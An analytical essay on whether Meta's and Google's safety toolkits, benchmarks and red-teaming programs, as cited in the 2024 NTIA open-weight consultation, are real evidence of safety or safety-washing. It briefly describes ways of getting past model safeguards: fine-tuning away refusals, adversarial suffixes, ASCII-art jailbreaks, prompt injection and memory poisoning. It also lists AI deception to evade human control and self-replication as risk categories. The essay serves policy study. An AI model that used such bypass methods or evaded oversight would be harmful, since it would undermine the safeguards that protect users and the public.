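# How AI developers use their own safety programs as evidence for releasing open-weight models

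## Open weights, developers' safety programs and what regulators need to know

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, regardless of its license. Meta's Llama models are the best-known family, and OpenAI released its own open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in 2025. Companies that release models this way also tend to fund safety work that others can use or join, such as filtering tools, test sets, and contests in which outsiders try to make the models misbehave. When governments consider restricting open release, these companies cite that work as a reason not to. How good a reason it is depends on the work. A filter can make many chatbots safer without giving regulators any evidence of what a determined person could do with a downloaded copy of the model.

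### What a release gives away

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus a modest amount of code to run it. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the model responds as its developer wants. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, pointed out that anyone who has the weights can skip that training (NTIA, 2024). They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, to adapt it to new purposes or remove the developer's safeguards.

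With a closed model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send prompts and receive answers. Because every request runs through machines the developer controls, it can keep logs, suspend accounts, add new filters, or switch the model off.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor, patch or withdraw the copies people have downloaded. Those copies run on other people's hardware, so the developer doesn't see the prompts. It can release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and the old one keeps working. Users of ordinary software want security updates because the flaws endanger them, but if the flaw is that a model will help write malware, the people who want that help will prefer the old version. Taking the file off the developer's website stops downloads from that site but doesn't affect existing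 copies. A license can forbid a use and a court can punish the breach, but neither deletes the file from a user's computer.

NTIA raised these problems in the Federal Register (2024) when it opened a consultation on open models. It warned that the lack of monitoring might make it easier to create nonconsensual sexual images of people or run mass disinformation campaigns. It also asked, without claiming to have an answer, whether there was a way to regain control of weights already in circulation, what that would cost and how reliable it would be. The copying argument hardly depends on the answer, since any technical lock would have to be in the file before the developer released it.

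Developers protect models partly by training them to refuse requests such as one for a nerve agent recipe, and partly by building safeguards around them, usually called system-level safeguards, such as a filter that screens each prompt. Fine-tuning can remove the trained refusals. System-level safeguards work only if whoever runs the model chooses to use them.

Closed models are also vulnerable to attack. In the same notice, NTIA cited 2023 work by Andy Zou and colleagues, who created strings of text that, when added to a prompt, drew objectionable answers from ChatGPT, Bard and Claude as well as from open models such as Llama 2. The company behind a closed model can, however, start blocking such a string once it learns of it. Regulators therefore need to know an open model's marginal risk, which is how much it adds to what people can already do with closed models and existing tools.

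### Toolkits, benchmarks and contests

In all the programs that developers cite, the developer pays so that other people can test or protect its models. Toolkits are the most practical kind. Llama Guard, which Meta publishes for use with models like its own, is a safety classifier, a separate model that labels prompts and answers as harmful or harmless so that the surrounding system can block the harmful ones. A bank that builds a customer-service bot on Llama can use Llama Guard instead of building its own filter. But Llama Guard does not stop someone who downloads Llama to write phishing emails, because that person will not use it.

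A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Meta's CyberSecEval, for example, measures among other things how often a model writes insecure code and how often it complies with requests to help with a cyberattack. Since anyone can rerun the tasks, outsiders can check a developer's figures and compare models. The scores apply only to the version tested, and a fine-tuned copy may score quite differently.

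Contests and bounties reward outsiders for finding failures through red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm. In 2025, OpenAI ran a public challenge with prizes for people who found new flaws in a gpt-oss model. A large and varied crowd will probably find flaws that a company's own staff missed.

*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), the product of an earlier NTIA consultation, recommended that federal agencies support independent evaluation and red-teaming through prizes, bounties and research funding. That support would come from the government, whereas a developer that funds its own contest also picks the target, the rules and the date.

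### The consultation of 2024

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, addressed open weights in Section 4.6, on "dual-use foundation models" whose weights are widely available. The order defined dual-use foundation models as those that learn from broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and show, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. Its examples include helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling offensive cyber operations, and evading human control through deception. Section 4.6 acknowledged that posting such weights online has substantial benefits for innovation, and gave the removal of safeguards as its example of the security risks. The Secretary of Commerce had 270 days, until late July 2024, to consult the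 public and report to the President. NTIA, which advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, took on this work.

NTIA spelled out that a model meets the definition even if the developer ships it with technical safeguards that try to keep users away from the dangerous capabilities. A developer therefore could not take a model out of the category by bundling a classifier with it, and could at most offer the classifier as evidence about the size of the risk.

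NTIA announced the consultation on February 21, 2024, and published the formal notice in the Federal Register on February 26, with comments due by March 27. The notice contained nine numbered questions, most of them in several parts. Some were about definitions, such as how many people must have access before weights count as widely available. Others were about how the risks of public weights compare with those of closed models and of other software and information. NTIA also asked how open weights could improve the safety and security of AI, which developers could answer by describing their toolkits and contests.

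The fifth question was harder for developers. The agency asked which evaluations could determine the risk of making a model's weights available, whether effective safeguards exist once the weights are available, and which components an outsider needs to evaluate, certify or red-team a model. A company could write a long, truthful answer about improving AI safety in general without addressing these points. Part of the seventh question was whether companies or governments have good procedures for deciding how widely to release a model. The agency gave scaling policies and preparedness frameworks, which are companies' own written rules for handling dangerous capabilities, as examples.

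On April 5, 2024, NTIA reported that it had received 332 written comments, including one in which Meta pointed to its own safety programs. Later that year, NTIA concluded that the evidence on marginal risk was not sufficient to justify restricting weights, but it kept the option open for future models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later order rescinded the one that had prompted NTIA's review on January 20, 2025, and Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, expands voluntary federal oversight of advanced models but does not require licensing. Under a voluntary system, officials will likely continue to depend on what developers choose to show them.

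### From greenwashing to safety-washing

Environmentalists use the word greenwashing for companies that present themselves or their products as kinder to the environment than they are. Critics of the technology industry adapted it to ethics, as "ethics washing". In 2022 the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* described both practices as gaining credibility through cosmetic or trivial steps. Its example of ethics washing was Meta's human rights assessment of Facebook's role in the genocide in Myanmar, which critics dismissed as a failure. A related term, open-washing, means calling a model open while withholding parts such as the training data. Critics use it to object to what a company releases, and "safety-washing" to object to what it claims.

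Scholl (2022), in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, proposed using the word "safetywashing" for AI. His starting example was a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron. He wrote that Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it, though he warned that the figures seemed to come from a source hostile to the company. He expected something similar in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. As money and attention flowed into the field, more people would have reason to present their projects as more helpful to it than they were. He thought a new company was already doing this when it described training models to operate every software interface in the world as the "safest path to general intelligence". The word is probably older, as one reader replied that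 it had been common among people working on AI ethics in 2018.

Scholl did not think that greenwashing has to be useless or insincere. Hotels that ask guests to reuse their towels probably save a little water, he wrote, and some of the people who put up the signs care about it. Llama Guard, similarly, does block harmful prompts. But the conclusion that the audience is meant to draw from such work can mislead. For open-weight releases, then, safety-washing means presenting work as proof of safety when the work does not reduce or measure the risk in question. Judging whether a program is safety-washing therefore requires looking at what the developer claims it shows. A developer can fairly say that it offers a free filter to businesses that use its model, but it needs a further argument to conclude that publishing the weights is low-risk.

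Accusations of safety-washing are easy to make but harder to settle than accusations of greenwashing, because an outsider can measure a factory's emissions but there is no agreed unit for the safety of an AI model. *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) lists tactics that exploit this vagueness, such as favoring whichever idea of safety suits the company, or conflating safety with other qualities that people want from AI. It is much easier to check whether a safety program addresses a specific risk, such as a stranger using downloaded weights to plan a cyberattack, than whether it addresses "safety" in general.

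Researchers have also given the word a narrower, statistical meaning. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safetywashing* that developers can pass off gains in general ability as gains in safety. To see how often safety benchmarks allow this, they collected 26 chat models' scores on twelve tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They measured each model's capability by its position along the first principal component of these scores, the single weighted combination on which the models differ most. This component accounted for 70.8% of the variation. They then computed the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their results on each safety benchmark.

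Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks track capability closely. Two common measures of alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, correlated with capability at 78.7% and 62.1%. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so by this measure the two alignment benchmarks behaved much like additional capability tests. These figures don't carry over to every safety score a developer might cite, because the models date from 2024 or earlier and testing whether people like a chatbot's answers is different from testing whether it refuses to help a criminal. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. They also point out that a more capable system causes fewer accidents but can do more harm in malicious hands. A rising safety score for an open-weight model may therefore come from the same improvement that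 makes the model more useful to an attacker.

### Five questions for a regulator

Regulators want assurance from developers, which NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) defined as providing "reliable evidence to external stakeholders" that AI systems are legal, effective, safe and otherwise trustworthy. NTIA published the resulting report on March 27, 2024, the day comments on open weights were due. That was too late for commenters to take it into account, but the agency collecting the developers' evidence had by then set out what good evidence looks like. In that report, Goodman describes accountability as a chain in which information about a system supports independent evaluation, and evaluation leads to consequences such as liability, regulation or lost business.

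That report and the wider auditing literature suggest five questions to ask about any safety program that a developer cites to defend releasing weights.

1. Who chose the tests and the judges?
2. Did the testing cover what someone holding the weights can do?
3. Did it end before the release?
4. Did the developer publish the failures?
5. Could the result have stopped or changed the release?

A developer that sets its own tests can pass them without cheating. The German Marshall Fund paper gives an example from privacy law. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment, and the assessors check the company against its own goals. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although in the same period courts had ruled against it in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law. *Frontier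 AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors define the criteria themselves instead of confirming the company's choices, and that they disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit. It also proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor.

In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of the accountability report, NTIA acknowledged that a company's own staff have better access to the system and that internal methods were then more mature than external ones. It still judged self-assessment unlikely to be enough, and quoted a commenter who called letting developers certify their own software "a clear conflict of interest".

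What the tests cover matters as much as who runs them. NTIA's list of questions for auditors includes whether a system is fit for its "intended, likely, or actual deployment context". Once weights are public, the likely contexts include copies with the refusals trained out and no filter attached. The executive order's definition included models that someone could easily modify to become dangerous. Testing the model as shipped, with its classifier switched on, fairly represents how a careful business would use it. Assessing what a skilled attacker could obtain calls for a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which the developer trains its own model toward harmful capability. Goodman distinguishes evaluations that check whether a system performs as its maker claims from those that judge it by criteria independent of the maker. A company can conclusively prove a modest claim about its filter without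 addressing the risk that concerns the regulator.

Timing matters more because open-weight releases can't be reversed. A company that hosts its own model can act on what testers find a month later, which is one reason the accountability report recommends evaluating some high-risk systems both before release and continuously afterward. Findings about open weights that arrive after release can improve the next model and warn businesses that use the current one, but they come too late to inform the release decision. Supporters of openness answer that large-scale scrutiny is possible only once everyone has the weights, and NTIA did list wider oversight by researchers and security experts among the benefits. This is a serious argument for openness in general, but that scrutiny can't give a regulator evidence at the time of release unless the developer has let some outsiders test the weights first.

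Without a record of failures, a reader can't tell whether a developer's safety test was hard or easy, and NTIA called disclosure of an audit's scope and method critical to its credibility. BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that compulsory publication of internal assessments would make firms examine themselves less thoroughly. Developers can also argue that a full list of successful attacks would help attackers. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, recommended a compromise to NTIA, in which a laboratory that audits itself would say publicly which dangerous capabilities it looks for, how it looks for them, and what it would do if it found them.

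The last of those commitments is the one voluntary programs make least often, as Meta's history illustrates. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit from Laura Murphy, formerly of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the lawyer Megan Cacace. The German Marshall Fund described the auditors as independent and their 89-page final report of July 2020 as scathing. The auditors called some of the company's decisions about President Trump's posts "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all of them, and nothing obliged her to adopt any. An audit can therefore be independent, and its critical findings can be published, without the company being bound to act on them. For an open-weight model, the evidence to look for is a statement,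 made before testing began, of which results would have prevented its release.

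## Meta's 2024 submission to the NTIA

Meta had been distributing Llama 2 since July 2023 when NTIA asked for comments on open weights in February 2024. Its 48-page submission addresses the agency's nine questions in order and ends with a list of recommendations, the first of which is that the government "minimize restrictive limitations on open source AI". (Meta calls its models open source, although its license forbids some uses of them.) The submission mentions Meta's safety programs throughout, usually in a sentence or two, so readers have to gather these mentions to see how much of the case they support.

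### The argument

Meta doesn't lay out its case as a series of premises, but a fair reconstruction would be:

1. When a developer publishes weights, many outsiders examine the model and find flaws that the developer's own staff would miss.
2. Meta tests its models before release, acts on what outsiders report afterward, and gives away tools that make systems built on its models safer.
3. Keeping weights private is not dependable protection, because people leak or steal weights and find ways around the safeguards on hosted models.
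4. Publishing weights therefore adds little or no risk beyond what closed models and existing technology already present.
5. If the United States restricts open release, other countries will supply the models that the world builds on.
6. Experts haven't yet agreed on how to measure the risks, so mandatory tests would be premature.
7. The government should therefore minimize restrictions on open release and concentrate on the responsible development of all models.

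Meta's toolkits, such as Llama Guard, and its red-teaming are mostly relevant to the claims that outsiders find flaws and that Meta acts on what it learns. They aren't evidence about whether other countries would overtake the United States or how easily a thief could copy a closed model, though Meta's arguments on those points might be right, and a regulator might even find them sufficient. The claim that publishing weights adds little risk is a harder case. NTIA wanted evidence on this claim, and an official who has just read about hundreds of red-teamers may well assume that they supplied it.

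### The programs in the order Meta cites them

The first safety program Meta cites is Llama Guard, on page 3. Meta writes that its open safeguards, "when combined with our models, increase safety at the system level", and presents them as part of releasing models responsibly. The claim is accurate as worded, but it covers only people who use the safeguards with the models.

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, described how they made the filter by fine-tuning the smallest Llama 2 model. Meta's own red team labeled 13,997 prompts with answers, and the researchers used three quarters for training and the rest for testing. The labels covered six kinds of harmful content, such as hate, sexual content and criminal planning. Chemical and biological weapons fell under "Guns & Illegal Weapons", which had 166 prompts, a little over 1% of the total. That is a reasonable proportion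 for moderating ordinary chatbots, but it provides little coverage of the dangers that the executive order listed. Inan and colleagues called their categories a sample and wrote that they didn't intend them as a comprehensive measure of how well the model mitigates risk.

Meta adds that its safeguards are "being standardized by MLCommons", a nonprofit consortium that develops benchmarks for AI systems. On page 33, however, Meta describes the MLCommons project as an effort to build common metrics and benchmarks for the risks of generative AI, which is a weaker outside endorsement than adopting a particular filter as a standard. MLCommons also commented in the consultation, arguing that developers should remain able to release open weights, partly for the sake of safety work. Its working group includes makers of closed models as well as open ones, so it does not simply represent Meta. But Meta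 collaborates with that group and wants the same policy, so a regulator should give the endorsement somewhat less weight.

On page 10 Meta lists ways for people to report violations of its use policy, software bugs and other problems, with a footnote about its bug bounty. On page 14 it says that since releasing Llama 2 it had tracked "dozens" of improvements, feature requests and bugs that developers reported, and that these led to changes in the next generation of models and to better tools such as Purple Llama, the project that includes Llama Guard and CyberSecEval.

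This is Meta's most direct evidence that outside scrutiny makes open models safer, and it is thin. Dozens of reports is few next to the 100 million downloads of Llama models cited in Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023), though most people who download a model surely aren't testing its safety. Meta counted feature requests with bugs and didn't say whether any report concerned a dangerous capability. In the announcement, Meta gave other reasons for the project. It wanted to address some of the risks covered by the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House, and it had built the cybersecurity tests with its own experts. Both accounts may be true.

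Reports also come only from people who want the flaw fixed. On page 14, Meta observes that a criminal who finds a weakness in a closed model is unlikely to report it, and that the company has to detect the problem alone. A criminal is no more likely to report a weakness in Llama 2, and Meta can't detect the problem in that case.

The examples on page 25 are better. Researchers had tricked BlenderBot 2, an earlier Meta chatbot, into remembering misinformation, and Meta says this helped it make BlenderBot 3 more resistant. Meta also cites a February 2024 paper by Fengqing Jiang and colleagues, who got around models' refusals with pictures made of keyboard characters, and says it will use their findings in future benchmarks. Outside researchers improved Meta's work in these cases. But Jiang and colleagues attacked closed models as well as Llama 2, so at least some of this scrutiny doesn't depend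 on publishing weights.

Meta reports on page 31 that over 350 people red-teamed Llama 2, including employees, contractors and specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and election fraud. Meta says it also tested specifically whether the model could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It then submitted Llama 2 to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, where more than 2,500 people tried to break models from several companies. A regulator can see from these figures how much effort Meta organized, but not what anyone found.

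Meta had already published some of the findings. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reported that the results of the weapons tests "were marginal and were mitigated". It also reported that, over several rounds of testing and retraining, the number of harmful answers an expert red-teamer could obtain from the smallest model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per hour.

Meta didn't quote the sentence about weapons to NTIA, though it was probably the most relevant one available. If Llama 2 could give little useful information to someone who wanted to build a weapon, removing its refusals would matter much less. But the evidence for the sentence is hard to judge, because Touvron and colleagues gave no scores for these tests and didn't describe how they ran them. "Mitigated" presumably refers to more safety training, which further fine-tuning can undo.

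A second difficulty with citing the red-teaming is that Meta used its results to train Llama 2-Chat, the version that holds conversations, but also published the pretrained models, which had not gone through safety training. On ToxiGen, a test for hate speech and similar content, the biggest pretrained model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time, against 0.01% for the chat version of the same size. Touvron and colleagues advised users of the pretrained models to be "particularly cautious" and to take extra steps before deploying them. A business could follow that advice, but someone who didn't want safety training could download a pretrained model instead of the chat version.

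On page 32, Meta calls CyberSecEval the most extensive cybersecurity safety benchmark to date. Meta says it used the benchmark on Code Llama-Instruct, a version of its programming model, to reduce cyber risks "prior to release", and that this gave honest users "one of the safest coding copilot tools available" (a coding copilot suggests code as a programmer works). Meta gives no figures to support this claim, which is the strongest it makes for any of its programs.

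Figures on insecure code and help with cyberattacks were available in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023). Bhatt and colleagues collected examples of insecure programming from open-source code, asked models to write similar code, and used automated rules to check whether the models repeated the mistakes. The most capable coding model they tested, a Code Llama-Instruct model, passed 75% of the time. They also sent 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks to seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families, which complied with about half of them on average. The Code Llama models complied more often than the general-purpose Llama 2 models. Bhatt and colleagues suggested that the coding models were better able to comply, and had possibly received less safety training.

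The published comparison didn't favor the specialized coding models, and Meta offered NTIA no other comparison. This doesn't prove that Code Llama was less safe than rival copilots, and Meta may have improved it after the tests. But this passage comes closer to safety-washing than anything else in the submission, because Meta presents the existence of a test as if it were a good result.

The day after Purple Llama launched, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) complained that its materials mentioned prompt injection only once and described it incorrectly. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. Meta's researchers added tests for it in *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024), published three weeks after the NTIA's comment period closed. Between 25% and 50% of the attacks succeeded on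 each model they tested. Whether or not Willison's complaint influenced the tests, it is the kind of public correction that Meta says openness encourages. But he was criticizing Meta's documents and didn't need Llama 2's weights to do so.

The last programs Meta describes, on pages 33 and 34, are industry initiatives. Besides the MLCommons project, Meta lists a University of California, Berkeley guide to managing the risks of general-purpose AI, a study of how 40 companies manage the risks of generative AI, and the AI Alliance, which it founded with IBM to promote open AI. It gives most attention to the release guidelines of the Partnership on AI, a group of companies, researchers and civil society organizations. Meta urges NTIA to consider building these guidelines into federal guidance and proposes using them to define which models count as having "widely available" weights. It discloses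 on page 7 that its vice president for AI research, Joelle Pineau, was vice-chair of the Partnership's board. These initiatives may produce good rules for companies, but Meta cites no result from them about the risk of any particular model.

### The comparison with existing risks

Meta agreed with NTIA that marginal risk is the right thing to measure, citing Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who had argued for this in February 2024. For the comparison with older technology, it worked through one example, phishing (sending deceptive emails to obtain passwords or install malware).

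Meta argued that criminals wrote phishing emails long before language models existed, and that an email does harm only when somebody acts on it. Stronger login systems protect people regardless of who or what wrote the message, and language models are good at detecting phishing. This argument is persuasive for phishing but doesn't carry over easily to weapons, where the equivalent of a stronger login might be tighter control over dangerous materials. Meta doesn't discuss such controls, and it would have to show that they exist and would work against someone with a capable model.

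To compare open models with closed ones, Meta relied on general points about stolen weights, accidental releases, disloyal employees and safeguards that attackers can bypass. It also argued that open models were catching up with closed ones, so weights of similar quality would be public anyway. As evidence, it cited Llama 2 outperforming GPT-3 on many benchmarks. This is weak evidence, because GPT-3 dates from 2020 and OpenAI had released GPT-4 a year before Meta submitted its comment.

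NTIA also asked whether governments or other groups could use open weights in new ways to threaten infrastructure, public health or defense. Meta replied that such groups will use any technology they can and would probably use both open and closed models, and it cited no tests. When NTIA asked which risks of publishing weights were most severe, Meta instead named a risk of regulation, the risk that the United States would restrict open models while other countries invested in them.

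A few months after its submission, Meta measured marginal risk more directly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a study in which teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had Llama 3 with web search, a library of scientific papers and the ability to run code. The plans of the teams with Llama 3 were not significantly better, and Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely. The study measured marginal risk because it had a control group. To show what an attacker could do with downloaded weights, Meta would also need to give teams a model without its trained refusals.

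In its March 2024 submission, Meta said only that it had engaged outside experts on chemical and biological risks in preparation for future releases. The work was under way, and Meta reported no results from it.

### What Meta concedes

Meta's answers include several candid admissions. The first, on page 14, is that problems in open models can be harder to fix because the developer cannot issue patches as it can for ordinary software. Elsewhere, Meta relies heavily on the comparison with software, citing Heartbleed, a 2014 vulnerability in a widely used encryption library, as an example of a flaw that the open-source community found and fixed. But that fix worked because website owners wanted to install it, and people who misuse a model would not want to install a fix.

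On page 16 Meta accepts that a "sophisticated and resourced developer" who has the model's code may remove its safety guardrails. It doesn't estimate how much skill or money this takes, though guardrails that only a government laboratory can remove are much more useful than ones a student can remove in an afternoon. Meta says it publishes code anyway because honest users need it to understand the model and counter malicious uses.

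In a discussion of privacy on page 18, Meta grants that closed models have an advantage because their owners can screen prompts for attempts to extract personal information. It then downplays the advantage by saying that such system-level techniques "have yet to be made resilient to repeated attacks or jailbreaks". Llama Guard is also a system-level technique that screens prompts, so the same objection applies to it.

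Meta writes on page 35 that it knows of no technical method for regaining control of published weights that determined, capable and well-funded actors couldn't overcome. It says it therefore concentrates on assessing models before release, and afterward on using the community's findings to improve future models and tools like Purple Llama. This is a sensible response, and it means the evidence has to come from work done before release, because whatever Meta learned and did by then is the only protection for copies run without Purple Llama's tools.

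Meta's researchers later described this limit in *CyberSecEval 3* (2024). They found that Llama 3 models complied with clearly malicious prompts, or with requests to run malicious code, between 1% and 26% of the time. They wrote that "benign cloud hosting services" could reduce both problems by monitoring use and running a filter such as Llama Guard 3. These safeguards depend on a benign host, and an attacker can host the model himself.

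Meta also accepted the reasoning behind a harder test, worst-case fine-tuning. It writes on page 37 that testers who want to imitate hostile governments need the weights, because such attackers are more likely to have them. On page 44 it adds that every developer, open or closed, should assume that bad actors could obtain its weights. Meta has the weights for Llama 2 and could have run this test on it, but it reports no such test. The closest it comes is a remark on page 18 that it checks whether fine-tuned models will reveal personal information to an adversary. That risk is real, but it is different from the risk that a model will help with weapons or cyberattacks.

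### Which programs came before Llama 2

A program could have informed the decision to release Llama 2 only if it produced results before July 2023.

| Program | When it took place | Could it have informed the release of Llama 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming by over 350 people, including weapons tests | Before release | Yes |
| DEF CON event | August 2023 | No |
| Developer reports through Meta's channels | After release | No |
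| CyberSecEval | Published December 7, 2023 | No |
| Llama Guard | Published December 7, 2023 | No |

Purple Llama arrived five months after the models it was supposed to protect. In the meantime, Meta's guide recommended that developers filter all of the model's inputs and outputs, and Meta supplied sample code for basic filtering. Companies could also use existing moderation services. But Inan and colleagues wrote in December that those services "fall short" as guardrails for chatbots, partly because each enforces a fixed policy that users can't adapt. So for five months Meta recommended filtering even though, according to its own researchers, good tools for it didn't exist.

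The dates also complicate Meta's statement that it used CyberSecEval on Code Llama-Instruct before releasing it. The first Code Llama models came out in August 2023, more than three months before Meta published the benchmark. The statement may refer to the largest version, which Meta released on January 29, 2024, or Meta may have used an early version of the tests internally. Meta did not clarify this in the submission.

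Meta could fairly respond that the consultation was about policy for future models, and that tools from December 2023 can inform every later release. In particular, Meta can run CyberSecEval on each new model before deciding whether to publish it. But for the benchmark to affect that decision, Meta would have to say which scores would lead it to hold a model back, and it names none.

Meta says in its submission that it sometimes decides against release, and it suggests on page 8 that developers of highly advanced models might begin by giving them to researchers. Meta publicly demonstrated Audiobox, a model that generates speech and other audio, but gave only a small group of researchers access to the model itself because people could use it to impersonate voices. It also chose not to release a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. These two decisions are better evidence of restraint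 than any of the toolkits, because Meta gave up a full release in both. A regulator can't learn from them how Meta would treat a future Llama, though, since Meta says that it decides case by case.

### Why mandatory benchmarks are "premature"

On page 30, Meta tells the NTIA that researchers haven't agreed how best to measure certain risks, so it is "premature to require specific measurements and benchmarks". It argues that governments that did so would probably end up with unreliable metrics that soon go out of date. Two pages later, Meta cites its own benchmark as grounds for calling Code Llama one of the safest tools of its kind.

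There is no strict contradiction here, because a company can find a test useful without thinking that the law should require it. Later events lend some support to Meta's view. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen collections of malicious-code prompts, Meta released three versions of CyberSecEval between December 2023 and August 2024. A rule written around the first version would not have covered prompt injection. However, each version added tests without replacing the old ones, so a rule that treated the first version as a minimum would have remained workable.

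Meta applies two standards of reliability to safety benchmarks. If they are too immature for a government to use in deciding whether a model is dangerous, they are also too immature for a company to use in declaring its model among the safest. Meta could have been consistent by presenting CyberSecEval as an early attempt at measurement and reporting its known weaknesses along with the scores. Bhatt and colleagues did roughly that in their paper's limitations section. They note, for example, that they tested only single requests and didn't check whether someone could combine a model's answers into a working attack.

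### Meta's case for common standards

The best defense of Meta is that it asked for common standards rather than asking the government to trust its programs. It wanted these standards to come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. It also urged NTIA to recommend adequate funding for the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body for evaluating advanced AI, and wanted the institute to work faster and cooperate with its counterparts abroad. On page 3, Meta says that NIST should standardize the evaluations, that thresholds could then be set against them, and that the results would help companies decide "how and whether" to release certain models. A company interested only in appearances would have little reason to ask for outside standards that might count against it.

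This is a good reply, and it makes it hard to accuse the submission as a whole of safety-washing. On this reading, the toolkits are Meta's contribution to a field that still lacks agreed measurements, and Meta is asking public bodies to supply those measurements. Meta even supports federal legislation, provided Congress bases it on common standards.

Meta asks for guidance, however. On page 41 it says that the government should build consensus around existing voluntary frameworks "rather than look to implement hard law at this time". The thresholds it has in mind would inform a decision that the developer would still make. Meta also warns on page 46 that restrictions on open models would curtail NIST's work on standards, but it does not explain why the agency couldn't continue testing models while some limits were in force.

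Meta and its critics mainly disagree about what to do until the standards exist. If nobody can yet measure the risk well, neither side can show whether publishing a powerful model's weights is safe. Meta thinks developers should remain free to publish in the meantime, because the benefits of openness are already visible and restrictions would let other countries take the lead. People who are more concerned that a published model can't be recalled will want the most capable models held back until the tests are ready. Meta asks for both the standards and minimal restrictions, without making either wait for the other.

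## Google and other commenters in the 2024 consultation

Google filed its comment with NTIA on March 27, 2024, the last day of the consultation. It could cite much the same evidence as Meta. It had just released the Gemma family of open-weight models, published a safety toolkit to go with them, and had its own staff red-team them. Meta asked the government to minimize restrictions on open release, but Google told NTIA to expect future models whose weights developers should generally not publish.

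### How Google defended the Gemma release

Google released Gemma on February 21, 2024, the day NTIA announced the consultation. In the Google blog post *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), Anne Bertucio and Helen King explained why the company considered the release responsible. They wrote that Google had weighed the benefits against the risk of misuse in an internal review and tested the models, and that it was giving developers a Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with guidance and tools for building safer applications.

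Google wrote that it held Gemma to a higher standard than its proprietary models when evaluating the risk of abuse or harm, because fewer mitigations exist for open models. Google can't repair or withdraw a downloaded copy, so the tests before release have to catch more. This reasoning implies that Google didn't consider the toolkit an adequate substitute for the filters it runs itself, since it would otherwise have had no reason to apply a higher standard.

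It is hard to tell how much higher the bar was, because Google named no result that would have stopped the release in its blog post or its comment to NTIA. Google told NTIA that it gave Gemma the same types of dangerous-capability tests as its most powerful models, and that it allowed for uncertain measurement and the fact that a release can't be undone. That sounds more like reading the same scores cautiously than running more tests or demanding better scores. The blog post gives one specific result, that Gemma's safety was state of the art when people compared answers side by side, and that result is about the models as Google shipped them.

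Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) describes the tests more fully. Google's testers fine-tuned a base model to make it as prone as possible to undesirable actions, then measured on a continuous scale how close it came to a dangerous capability. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, and autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Google called the result an "upper bound" on the model's behavior. Meta's comment lacked this kind of worst-case fine-tuning test, which suits Gemma well because Google had published the pretrained models alongside the instruction-tuned ones.

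Google reported no "results of concern" for Gemma, but it gave NTIA no scores, and it had chosen the tests and judged the results itself. It also didn't make clear whether testers only made the model more willing to do harm or also taught it new skills with specialized data, as a well-funded attacker might. The Gemma models had 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, and they probably had little dangerous capability for anyone to bring out. Their results therefore don't show what Google would do with a model whose results came close to being a concern. Still, unlike Llama Guard and CyberSecEval, Google's test addressed the question that NTIA had asked about evaluations.

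### The toolkit and its limits

In its comment, Google recommended that developers share and use "AI responsibility tools" and gave its own toolkit as an example. Like Llama Guard, the toolkit is for businesses that want their products to behave appropriately. Google also mentioned a method for building safety classifiers from only a few examples, which lets a small company write a filter for its own rules without labeling thousands of prompts.

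Google was clearer than Meta about what such tools can't do. Right after describing the toolkit, it wrote, "we recognize its limitations". It said that once a developer publishes a model's full weights, third parties can potentially remove or bypass any safety measure or content filter, and that mitigations against unintended behavior are vulnerable to hostile fine-tuning. A reader of the whole comment could hardly conclude that the toolkit protects the public from someone who downloads Gemma to do harm, so it is hard to call Google's use of the toolkit safety-washing, even though Google, like Meta, was citing its own product to a regulator.

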